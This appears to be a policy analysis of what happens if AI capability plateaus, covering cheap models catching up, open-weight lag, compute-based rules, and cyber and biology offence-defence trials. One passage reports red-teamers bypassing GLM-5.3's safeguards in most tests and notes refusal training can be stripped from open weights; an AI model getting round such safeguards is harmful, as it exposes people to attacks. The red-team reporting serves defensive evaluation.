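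How soon this happens depends on whether better methods keep arriving and spreading. If hardware alone improved, by 1.4-fold a year, the company would wait about 20 years and the hobbyist about 34. Better methods may spread slowly because developers keep them secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

Leaders could also stay dominant without better models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching inconvenient for customers. In contests such as high-speed trading, even a tiny advantage can win most of the profit. Leaders would also have more chips, so they could run more and faster copies of their models for defense. That might be enough to search all of a country's important software for flaws, but it would help much less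 against a new pathogen.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that cheap "meek" models can approach the capability of the best ones even while the leading developers keep multiplying their budgets.

The paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 a year on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. That growth rate still looks reasonable, since it lies between Epoch AI's recent estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. For both developers, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, and training methods become 2.8 times as efficient. Even the fixed budget therefore buys 3.92 times as much effective compute (1.4 × 2.8) as the year before.

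In the usual scaling law the avoidable error is A·C^(−α), with α about 0.155. The unavoidable error is the same for both developers, so it cancels out. Let *s* be the shared growth factor of 3.92, *g* the leader's extra factor of 3.57 and C₀ the compute that both start with. After *t* years the gap between them is

gap = A·C₀^(−α) × [s^(−αt) − (s·g)^(−αt)]

The first term in the brackets is the fixed budget's error, which falls by 19% a year. The second is the leader's, which falls by 34% a year. The gap starts at zero, and it returns towards zero in the end because both terms do. It is largest when the two errors are shrinking by the same absolute amount per year, which happens when

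ln(s) × s^(−αt) = ln(s·g) × (s·g)^(−αt)

Solving for *t* gives

t = ln[ln(s·g) ÷ ln(s)] ÷ (α × ln g)

With the paper's values, ln(s·g) is 2.64 and ln(s) is 1.37, so their ratio is 1.93 and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.66. Dividing this by 0.155 × 1.27 puts the peak at about 3.3 years. The starting budget cancels out, so the timing is the same whether both developers begin with $1,000 or $1 million.

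| Years after the budgets part | Avoidable error with a fixed budget | Avoidable error with a growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of the starting level | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 65% | 44% | 21 points |
| 3.3 | 50% | 26% | 24 points |
| 5 | 35% | 13% | 22 points |
| 10 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.03% | 1.4 points |

By the tenth year the leader is spending about 336,000 times as much as its rival, but its advantage is less than half what it was at its peak. By the twentieth it would be spending over $100 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of the world economy, so its budget would have to stop growing long before then. The date of the peak is sensitive to α, and an older scaling law with an α of 0.057 puts it at nine or ten years instead.

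The developer with a fixed budget falls further behind the leader in time even as the gap in error shrinks. On the same figures, that developer takes 1.93 years to achieve what the leader achieves in one, so after ten years its model is as good as the leader's was after about five. The gap in error shrinks only because the leader's extra years of progress reduce the error by less and less.

The derivation also assumes a fixed training distribution, meaning that both developers train their models to predict the same kind of text. There is only so much to learn from human text, so the rival's model eventually learns what the leader's model has learned. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can change what there is to learn, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result holds for models trained that way. This is a serious limitation for today's reasoning models. A model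 can also have a small average error and still fail at something important. Few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that has not learned its rules can get those words wrong without raising its average error much.

People who only want to run a model may catch up much faster than those who train their own. If the cost of inference falls tenfold, a user can run a model ten times as large for the same money. Training the larger model well takes about a hundred times as much compute, because the training data must grow with the model, but the user does not pay for that. The gains end when the user can afford to run the best existing model, which is possible only if its owner sells access or releases it.

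The paper's evidence fits this picture better for running models than for training them. Among models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, the best had moved much closer to the overall leader on a test of general knowledge. For models with a fixed number of parameters, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap with the leader looked constant or was growing.

### Abilities that converge and abilities that do not

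*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, corrects the general claim. It shows that whether cheap models catch up depends on how one measures ability. If a measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap always closes eventually. On many measures without a limit, the leader stays ahead permanently or pulls further away.

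They illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the AI's work at regular intervals and wants it to be as accurate as possible between checks. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer eventually notices little difference between a cheap model and the best one. The second wants the AI to complete the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. Tasks can always get longer, so a stronger model remains worth paying for.

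For example, suppose an AI has the same chance of making a mistake at each step of a task and cannot recover from one. Suppose also that, over some period, the cheap model's error rate falls tenfold and the leading model's falls a hundredfold.

| | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model at the start | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
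| Leading model at the start | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| Cheap model later | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| Leading model later | 0.001% | 99.99% | About 69,000 steps |

Both engineers are using the same two models, but the leading model's advantage drops from nine percentage points to one for the first engineer and grows from about 600 steps to more than 68,000 for the second.

Fogelson and colleagues also find that the gap can close on a measure with no upper limit. If the measure rises smoothly enough, this happens only when it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. When compute grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the leader's line is steeper, so the gap widens. Taking the logarithm again turns the fixed ratio between the two lines into a fixed gap.

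This dividing line rises very slowly. Going from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations raises the double logarithm only as much as going from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰. Most measures of AI ability that have no upper limit rise much faster. The Epoch index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the leader's advantage on it would widen for as long as the leader's compute grew faster than other developers'. Time horizons rise even faster than the Epoch index.

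Many dangerous abilities have a threshold past which further improvement may add little to the harm. One example is reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Cheap models will eventually reach that threshold if hardware and shared methods keep improving. Other dangers, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly an attack adapts to defenders, have no obvious limit. For those, the largest spenders could stay ahead as long as the frontier kept moving.

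A plateau would remove much of this distinction. If the best model could manage tasks of up to 69,000 steps but no longer, cheaper models would eventually match it, and the second engineer would have no reason to pay more. The largest spenders could still run more AI workers. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so the United States could run more AI workers than China even if their models were equally capable.

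### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone with enough hardware can run open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models indicates how quickly capability spreads. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so the size of the lag depends on how one measures it.

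Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 also found that the gap had reopened.

For security risks, hacking ability is a more relevant measure than general capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on the short tasks it matched closed models that were four months older, and on the simulated networks it matched closed models that were about seven months older. For most of 2025, open-weight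 models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, followed within months. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a version of the Epoch index that covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this result alongside a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

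| What the evaluators measured | Published | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. AISI's simulated networks also had no people defending them, so an open model that matches an older model there may not match it in an attack on a well-run company.

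Most leading open-weight models still need expensive servers. Models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier when Epoch AI measured them in August 2025. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their lag in everyday use may be longer.

The lag has stayed short partly because developers of open-weight models, unlike the meek developer with $1,000 a year, increase their budgets and learn from the leaders' models. In a plateau the leaders' models would stop improving, so even a follower a year behind would have time to catch up. The lag measured in months would keep growing because the closed models' record would get older, but the difference in ability would shrink.

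### Chinese models in American companies

Cheap models are already spreading through ordinary business. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in the American economy. It found that companies of all sizes were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative competitive on both price and performance. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

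The report argues that much of China's apparent progress comes from American models. It cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. If copying accounts for most of the progress, American companies could slow the spread by guarding their models better. But copying alone could not explain why a model is cheap to run, since that also takes good engineering.

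The committees also say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in critical areas, especially hacking. If this means the lag is now under six months, the claim is stronger than the evidence, because Barry puts the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind. More importantly, a six-month lag gives little protection if the closed models of six months ago were already dangerous.

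The spread of capability could also slow for commercial or political reasons. Chinese developers have state support but are making heavy losses, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. None of this would remove models that people have already downloaded. In a plateau, those models would also stay close to the best available, whereas today they become outdated within months.

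### Rules based on training compute

The spread of cheap capability weakens rules that single out models by their training compute. European rules have focused on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and American rules on those trained with more than 10²⁶. Compute is easy to count before anyone knows what a model can do, and for years it was a fair guide to which models were most capable.

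Training compute has become a much worse guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than twice the European threshold, and gives it 126 points on its capability index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. A rule based on that threshold would cover GPT-4 but miss the more capable Kimi K2.5. xAI's Grok 4 scored nearly the same as Kimi K2.5, but Epoch's more speculative estimate is that it took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 86 times as many.

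Better methods explain part of this. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability 2.8-fold a year, an ability that first requires training compute at the American threshold will require less than the European threshold after about two years and three months. Distillation also lets capable models stay under a threshold if the rule counts only the compute used to train the smaller model, not its teacher. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to supervise more and more developers, including many whose models are harmless.

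A plateau would make a fixed compute threshold even less useful. The leading developers might stop training ever larger models, while others reached the same abilities with less compute every year. Eventually, nobody would need to exceed the threshold to have a dangerous model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators either monitor far more systems or find other targets, such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. Algorithms are much harder to control than data centres, because someone who changes jobs can take the idea for one with them.

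Limits on chip exports have a similar weakness. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that on measures with an upper limit, such controls only delay a rival, as long as its hardware and methods keep improving, however slowly. In a plateau, all of the leader's abilities would have an upper limit, so controls would only delay the rival in matching them. Controls would still limit how many copies of its AI the rival could run, which matters for surveillance, large cyberattacks and military planning.

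### Restricted release and the policies that remain

Restricted release works only while the best models are ahead of everyone else's. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations so they could repair their software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could also build complete cyberattacks without human help.

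Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI had already found that the safeguards of other recent open-weight models barely hindered its testing. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, users can often remove its training to refuse, and the developer can no longer ban them or withdraw the model.

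Restricting access gave organisations time, and they used it. Whether five months was enough depends on how many of those vulnerabilities their owners fixed. In a plateau, a developer could create such an adaptation buffer only once for each existing ability. After that it would have no stronger model to hold back, and restrictions on the old one would achieve little once an equally good model was free to download. The White House's voluntary framework has a similar gap. It reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly not open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

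Some policies would still work after good models had spread, because they do not depend on who has one. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Pilz and colleagues would control the physical inputs that an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. They also want cloud companies to check who their large customers are and to be able to shut down harmful systems quickly. These cloud measures would catch someone trying to run a million copies of a model, but they would miss anyone running a single copy on a gaming graphics card.

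Other measures need to start while few people have a dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test their models for such abilities and share the results with governments, which could then strengthen defences or pay developers to build defensive tools. In a plateau, governments could also estimate when each existing ability would become cheap. The House committees' recommendations include building American open models, tracking which models organisations use and sharing information about threats. American models would reduce dependence on China, but if their parameters were public, they would spread dangerous abilities just as widely.

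Pilz and colleagues accept that some abilities may be too dangerous to allow to spread, for instance if they strongly favour attackers or if nobody can control the model. They suggest that governments prepare ways to restrict such abilities, including moratoria on particular kinds of research. Developers could also agree to pause, but this works only while few of them can build the model. As training gets cheaper, a lasting pause would need worldwide supervision of computing, and each year more people would be able to break it.

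## Whether cheap capability helps attackers more than defenders

Once everyone has equally good AI, the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Both can use the same model to look for the same weakness, and falling prices let both search more. Cheap AI may affect cybersecurity and biosecurity very differently, because defenders can remove a software flaw once they find it but can't remove the weaknesses of the human body in the same way.

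### How more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that when both sides of a conflict invest more, the increase often favours attackers if investment is low and defenders if it is already high. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

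Their example from computer security is the zero day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero days is

zero days = A × (1 − D/N)

The term in brackets is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. If both sides find the same number of flaws, x, the attacker ends up with x × (1 − x/N) zero days. That number rises at first, because two small random searches rarely find the same flaws, and peaks when each side has found half the flaws. Beyond that point the defender finds most of what the attacker finds, and the number falls, reaching zero when both sides have found every flaw.

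Falling costs have the same effect as rising investment, because the same budget pays for more searching. The table shows an example in which each year's new software contains 1,000 flaws, both sides have fixed and equal budgets, and search costs fall fourfold a year. At the start, each budget is enough to find 10 flaws. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many flaws real software contains.

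| Years of falling costs | Flaws each side finds | Zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 38 |
| 2 | 160 | 134 |
| 3 | 640 | 230 |
| 4 | All 1,000 | 0 |

The attacker's stock of zero days peaks at 250 after about 2.8 years. If only hardware improved, and costs fell 1.4-fold a year, the peak would come after almost 12 years. The attacker would then have at least 90 zero days for six and a half years, compared with about 19 months at the faster rate. On this model, a slow fall in costs is dangerous because it prolongs the period in which the attacker has many zero days.

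A plateau in AI capability helps defenders finish securing their software. While models keep improving, each new one may find kinds of flaw that the last one missed, so defenders have to search old code again. In a plateau, the best available AI can find only a fixed set of flaws. If defenders fixed all of those, attackers who relied on the same AI could not find the flaws that remained.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that defenders gain if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which highly optimised search tools might make more likely. Their point would apply to a plateau, in which attackers and defenders would probably use similar models.

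The model's most doubtful assumption is that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. But someone has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. If defenders repair a share *f* of the flaws they find, the attacker is left with x × (1 − *f*·x/N) usable flaws. When *f* is less than half, this number never falls, however much both sides search. Cheaper searching then helps only the attacker, so the speed of repair matters more than the price of AI.

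### Claude Mythos and the models that followed

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

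Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

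How much this head start mattered depends on what other models could already do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in code from building an exploit for it. Building an exploit means working out how to use the flaw, for example to run the attacker's own program on someone else's computer.

Epoch combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

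The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But they had also started spending far more on searching, so an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but the result suggests that the skill was not unique to Mythos.

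Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier flatly rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Epoch concludes more cautiously that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. That is still a real advantage, because people have to check every alarm.

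The predicted surge in hacking did not come immediately. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported, a month after the model was announced, that some security specialists thought the wider reaction overblown. Few people outside the chosen organisations had the model then, so the absence of a surge that month is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone had it.

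Others soon caught up. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities from malicious users. By September GLM-5.3 offered some of the same abilities as a free download. In October Anthropic switched to giving security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models. Restricting access therefore gave defenders a lead of months in building exploits, and perhaps very little lead in finding flaws.

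### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

An AI can search a thousand programs for flaws at once, but people do most of the work that follows. They have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers, often volunteers, then have to design a fix that does not break anything else. On 22 May, Anthropic published figures for its search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

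| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that people also rated as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers, including some unchecked ones | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws with a fix | 75 |

A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The number of fixes was low partly because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce.

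The problem remained almost five months into the project, when Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 findings of all kinds, Anthropic had reported 2,096 that were still waiting for a confirmed fix, and maintainers had fixed 202. Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure of 421 fixes, which is still less than 2% of the findings. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, could not reconcile the two counts of fixes.

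The size of the backlog overstates the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Some findings were not security flaws, and attackers would have to find the same flaws themselves before using them. Still, the repair rate is far below half, in the range where cheaper searching helps only attackers unless maintainers catch up.

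Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model. The delay in open-source software therefore depends largely on who does the work and whether anyone pays them. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview.

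Cheaper AI would speed up repairs if it could take over the checking and fixing, but at present it seems better at attack. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. If that gap persisted into a plateau, falling prices would add to the checking and fixing faster than they helped defenders keep up.

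### Two flaws in most of the web

Even a fix protects only the computers where someone installs it. In October 2026, developers released fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026) reports that PHP's security team had known about the flaws since at least 2024 but made little progress because every fix had drawbacks and nobody saw a practical way to exploit them.

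AI agents helped show that the danger was real. OpenAI led a group that worked on the problem for two months, and *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role. Researchers at the security company Wiz also used AI and found the flaws independently. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap between searches favours defenders, but it also means that an attacker with similar AI might have found the same flaws.

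Some attackers apparently did know of them. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, and says mass activity began soon after the release. A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Google has reported that hackers now use AI to do this.

*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes how governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included Japanese banks. Five days later, researchers had counted more than 50,000 attempted attacks from 70 countries on one set of decoy servers. However, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found that nobody had publicly reported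 a successful attack on a real organisation.

The defence had worked so far, with a few days of disruption, but the flaws were also hard to use. One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack. The security company Trail of Bits says it has a method that works reliably on ordinary servers, but it has not published it. In a plateau with falling costs, more and more people could afford to have AI look for such a method.

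Some servers will never get an official fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed versions for the four newest branches of PHP and none for version 8.1 or older. Owners can upgrade, but no one maintains many old websites and devices. These stay open to attack until somebody replaces them or takes them offline, so a plateau alone does not help them.

### The cost of hurried fixes

Installing fixes quickly is risky too. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network outage stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government had no sign that the outages were linked or that an attack was involved.

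The NSA's outage is the best evidence that hurried security fixes can do harm. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after staff installed the PHP fixes, though the agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing over the summer, but it has not said what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The outages show how fragile large systems are, but only the NSA's has a reported connection to flaws that AI found.

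The general worry is still reasonable. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials said that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more downtime. If each update has a 1% chance of taking a system down, the chance of at least one outage in a year is 11% with 12 updates and 45% with 60. Longer testing would lower the risk per update but leave each flaw open for longer.

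A plateau would ease this trade-off once defenders had worked through the backlog, because fewer urgent fixes would arrive. The years before that could be worse than the present, because attackers could search for flaws more cheaply every month, and hospitals or power companies would have to choose between installing an untested fix and leaving a known flaw in place.

### What trials have found in biology

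In biology, the main fear is that AI will help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

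Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that represent the work of making a virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, so the trial found no sign that AI helped people complete it.

The study did find signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered success, to 2.62.

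So the trial makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a doubling. Even a 1.4-fold rise in each attacker's chance of success would matter if there are many potential attackers, because the expected number of successful attacks would rise by the same factor.

Results from tests on paper and on computers are more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 beginners answered biology questions or did computing tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also cites work in which current models could accurately guide a user through making a live virus.

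Other trials are smaller or older. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025 with 8 and 10 participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the AI company Reflection's Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model, as an aid to planning.

| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
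| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | 100 | Written tasks | Slight gain, not statistically significant |
| RAND, with unnamed models | 15 teams | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of help |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Leaned towards AI, too small to tell |
| Computer and written tasks, 2026 | 57 | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
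| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Reflection, 2026 | 20 | Written plans | Median score of zero with either model |

In Reflection's trial, most beginners still could not produce a workable plan with a recent model, since 17 of the 20 scored zero. But every participant used AI, so the trial cannot show how much AI helped, and Reflection says the result is not statistically significant. The company is only beginning its own laboratory trials of more capable models.

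### Why laboratory results lag behind written ones

Written tests measure knowledge, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Biologists learn much of this by watching and practising. Both groups in the 2025 trial named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any AI model.

Beginners also struggle to use AI well because they don't know what to ask or which answers to doubt. In the hardest planning task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Over the eight weeks, they came to see AI as less useful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

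A large gain in knowledge can add little to the final result. Suppose 90% of beginners can find good enough instructions online, but only 7% have the skill to carry them out. About 6.3% will succeed, and an AI that gave everyone perfect instructions would raise this only to 7%. The same AI could look several times better than a search engine on a written test made up of questions that are hard to answer online.

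The trial is less reassuring about a plateau that began now, because it used models from mid-2025 and AI would level off at its late-2026 abilities. Real attackers could also work in teams or for longer than the trial's eight weeks. People with some university training in biology may benefit more than beginners because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

Lower prices alone would have made no difference to anyone in the trial, because participants could already use the best models as much as they liked. A conversation with a model about laboratory work already costs little, so a further fall in price would remove hardly any barrier. Price matters more for automated laboratories, where AI plans experiments and machines carry them out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that such systems exist. If they became cheap and easy to rent, they could make up for beginners'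 lack of practical skill, even if the AI itself had stopped improving.

### Defences outside the model

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and laboratories usually order it from specialised companies. Before a company ships an order, it can compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. These checks work whether or not the customer has a capable AI.

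If four out of five DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for the fifth. Partial coverage is less of a problem for vaccination, since protecting four people out of five still slows an outbreak. Governments could require every supplier to screen, but one country's law does not bind suppliers in another. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory also need a similar check built in.

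AI can also make nucleic acid screening harder. Wittmann and colleagues found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that existing screening software could not reliably recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers on updates that greatly improved detection. Screening is therefore similar to computer security in that suppliers can update their software quickly and cheaply.

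If an attack gets past these checks, defence depends on slow physical work. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. Britain and the United States authorised their first Covid vaccines that December, after trials in tens of thousands of people, and producing enough doses for the world took much longer. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days, though it could save more with a pathogen that scientists understand less well.

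Governments can prepare other measures before they know which pathogen will come. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early. Stocks of good masks and cleaner air in buildings protect people against many airborne diseases. These measures need factories, installation and upkeep, and cheap AI can replace little of that spending.

### When a plateau helps each side

Defenders in both fields would gain time from a plateau, but they need very different amounts of it.

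| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a defence | About two weeks to fix a serious flaw, once the maintainers start | About 11 months for the first Covid vaccines |
| Delivering it | Minutes where updates are automatic, never for some old systems | Months or years to make and give billions of doses |
| Cost of protecting one more user | Close to nothing | A dose, a mask or an air filter |
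| Main risk of hurrying | Outages | Unsafe or useless medicines |
| What attackers need besides AI | Access to a target | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| What cheaper AI changes most | How many flaws both sides can find | Possibly the cost of automated laboratory work |

In software, a plateau is safer if owners repair flaws faster than attackers can find and use them. That requires paid maintainers, automatic updates and an end to unsupported systems. Under those conditions, a rapid fall in AI prices helps because defenders get through the dangerous transition sooner. If repairs stay slow, each fall in price gives attackers more usable flaws. A secret model stronger than everyone else's would also weaken defense, since its owner could find flaws that no defender's AI could detect.

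Cyberattacks and biological attacks also differ in their worst outcomes. A cyberattack on hospitals or power stations can kill people, but staff can often restore the systems from backups. Mass death would probably require a long failure of several essential services, or an attack on something like a nuclear warning system. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, and the deaths it causes are irreversible.

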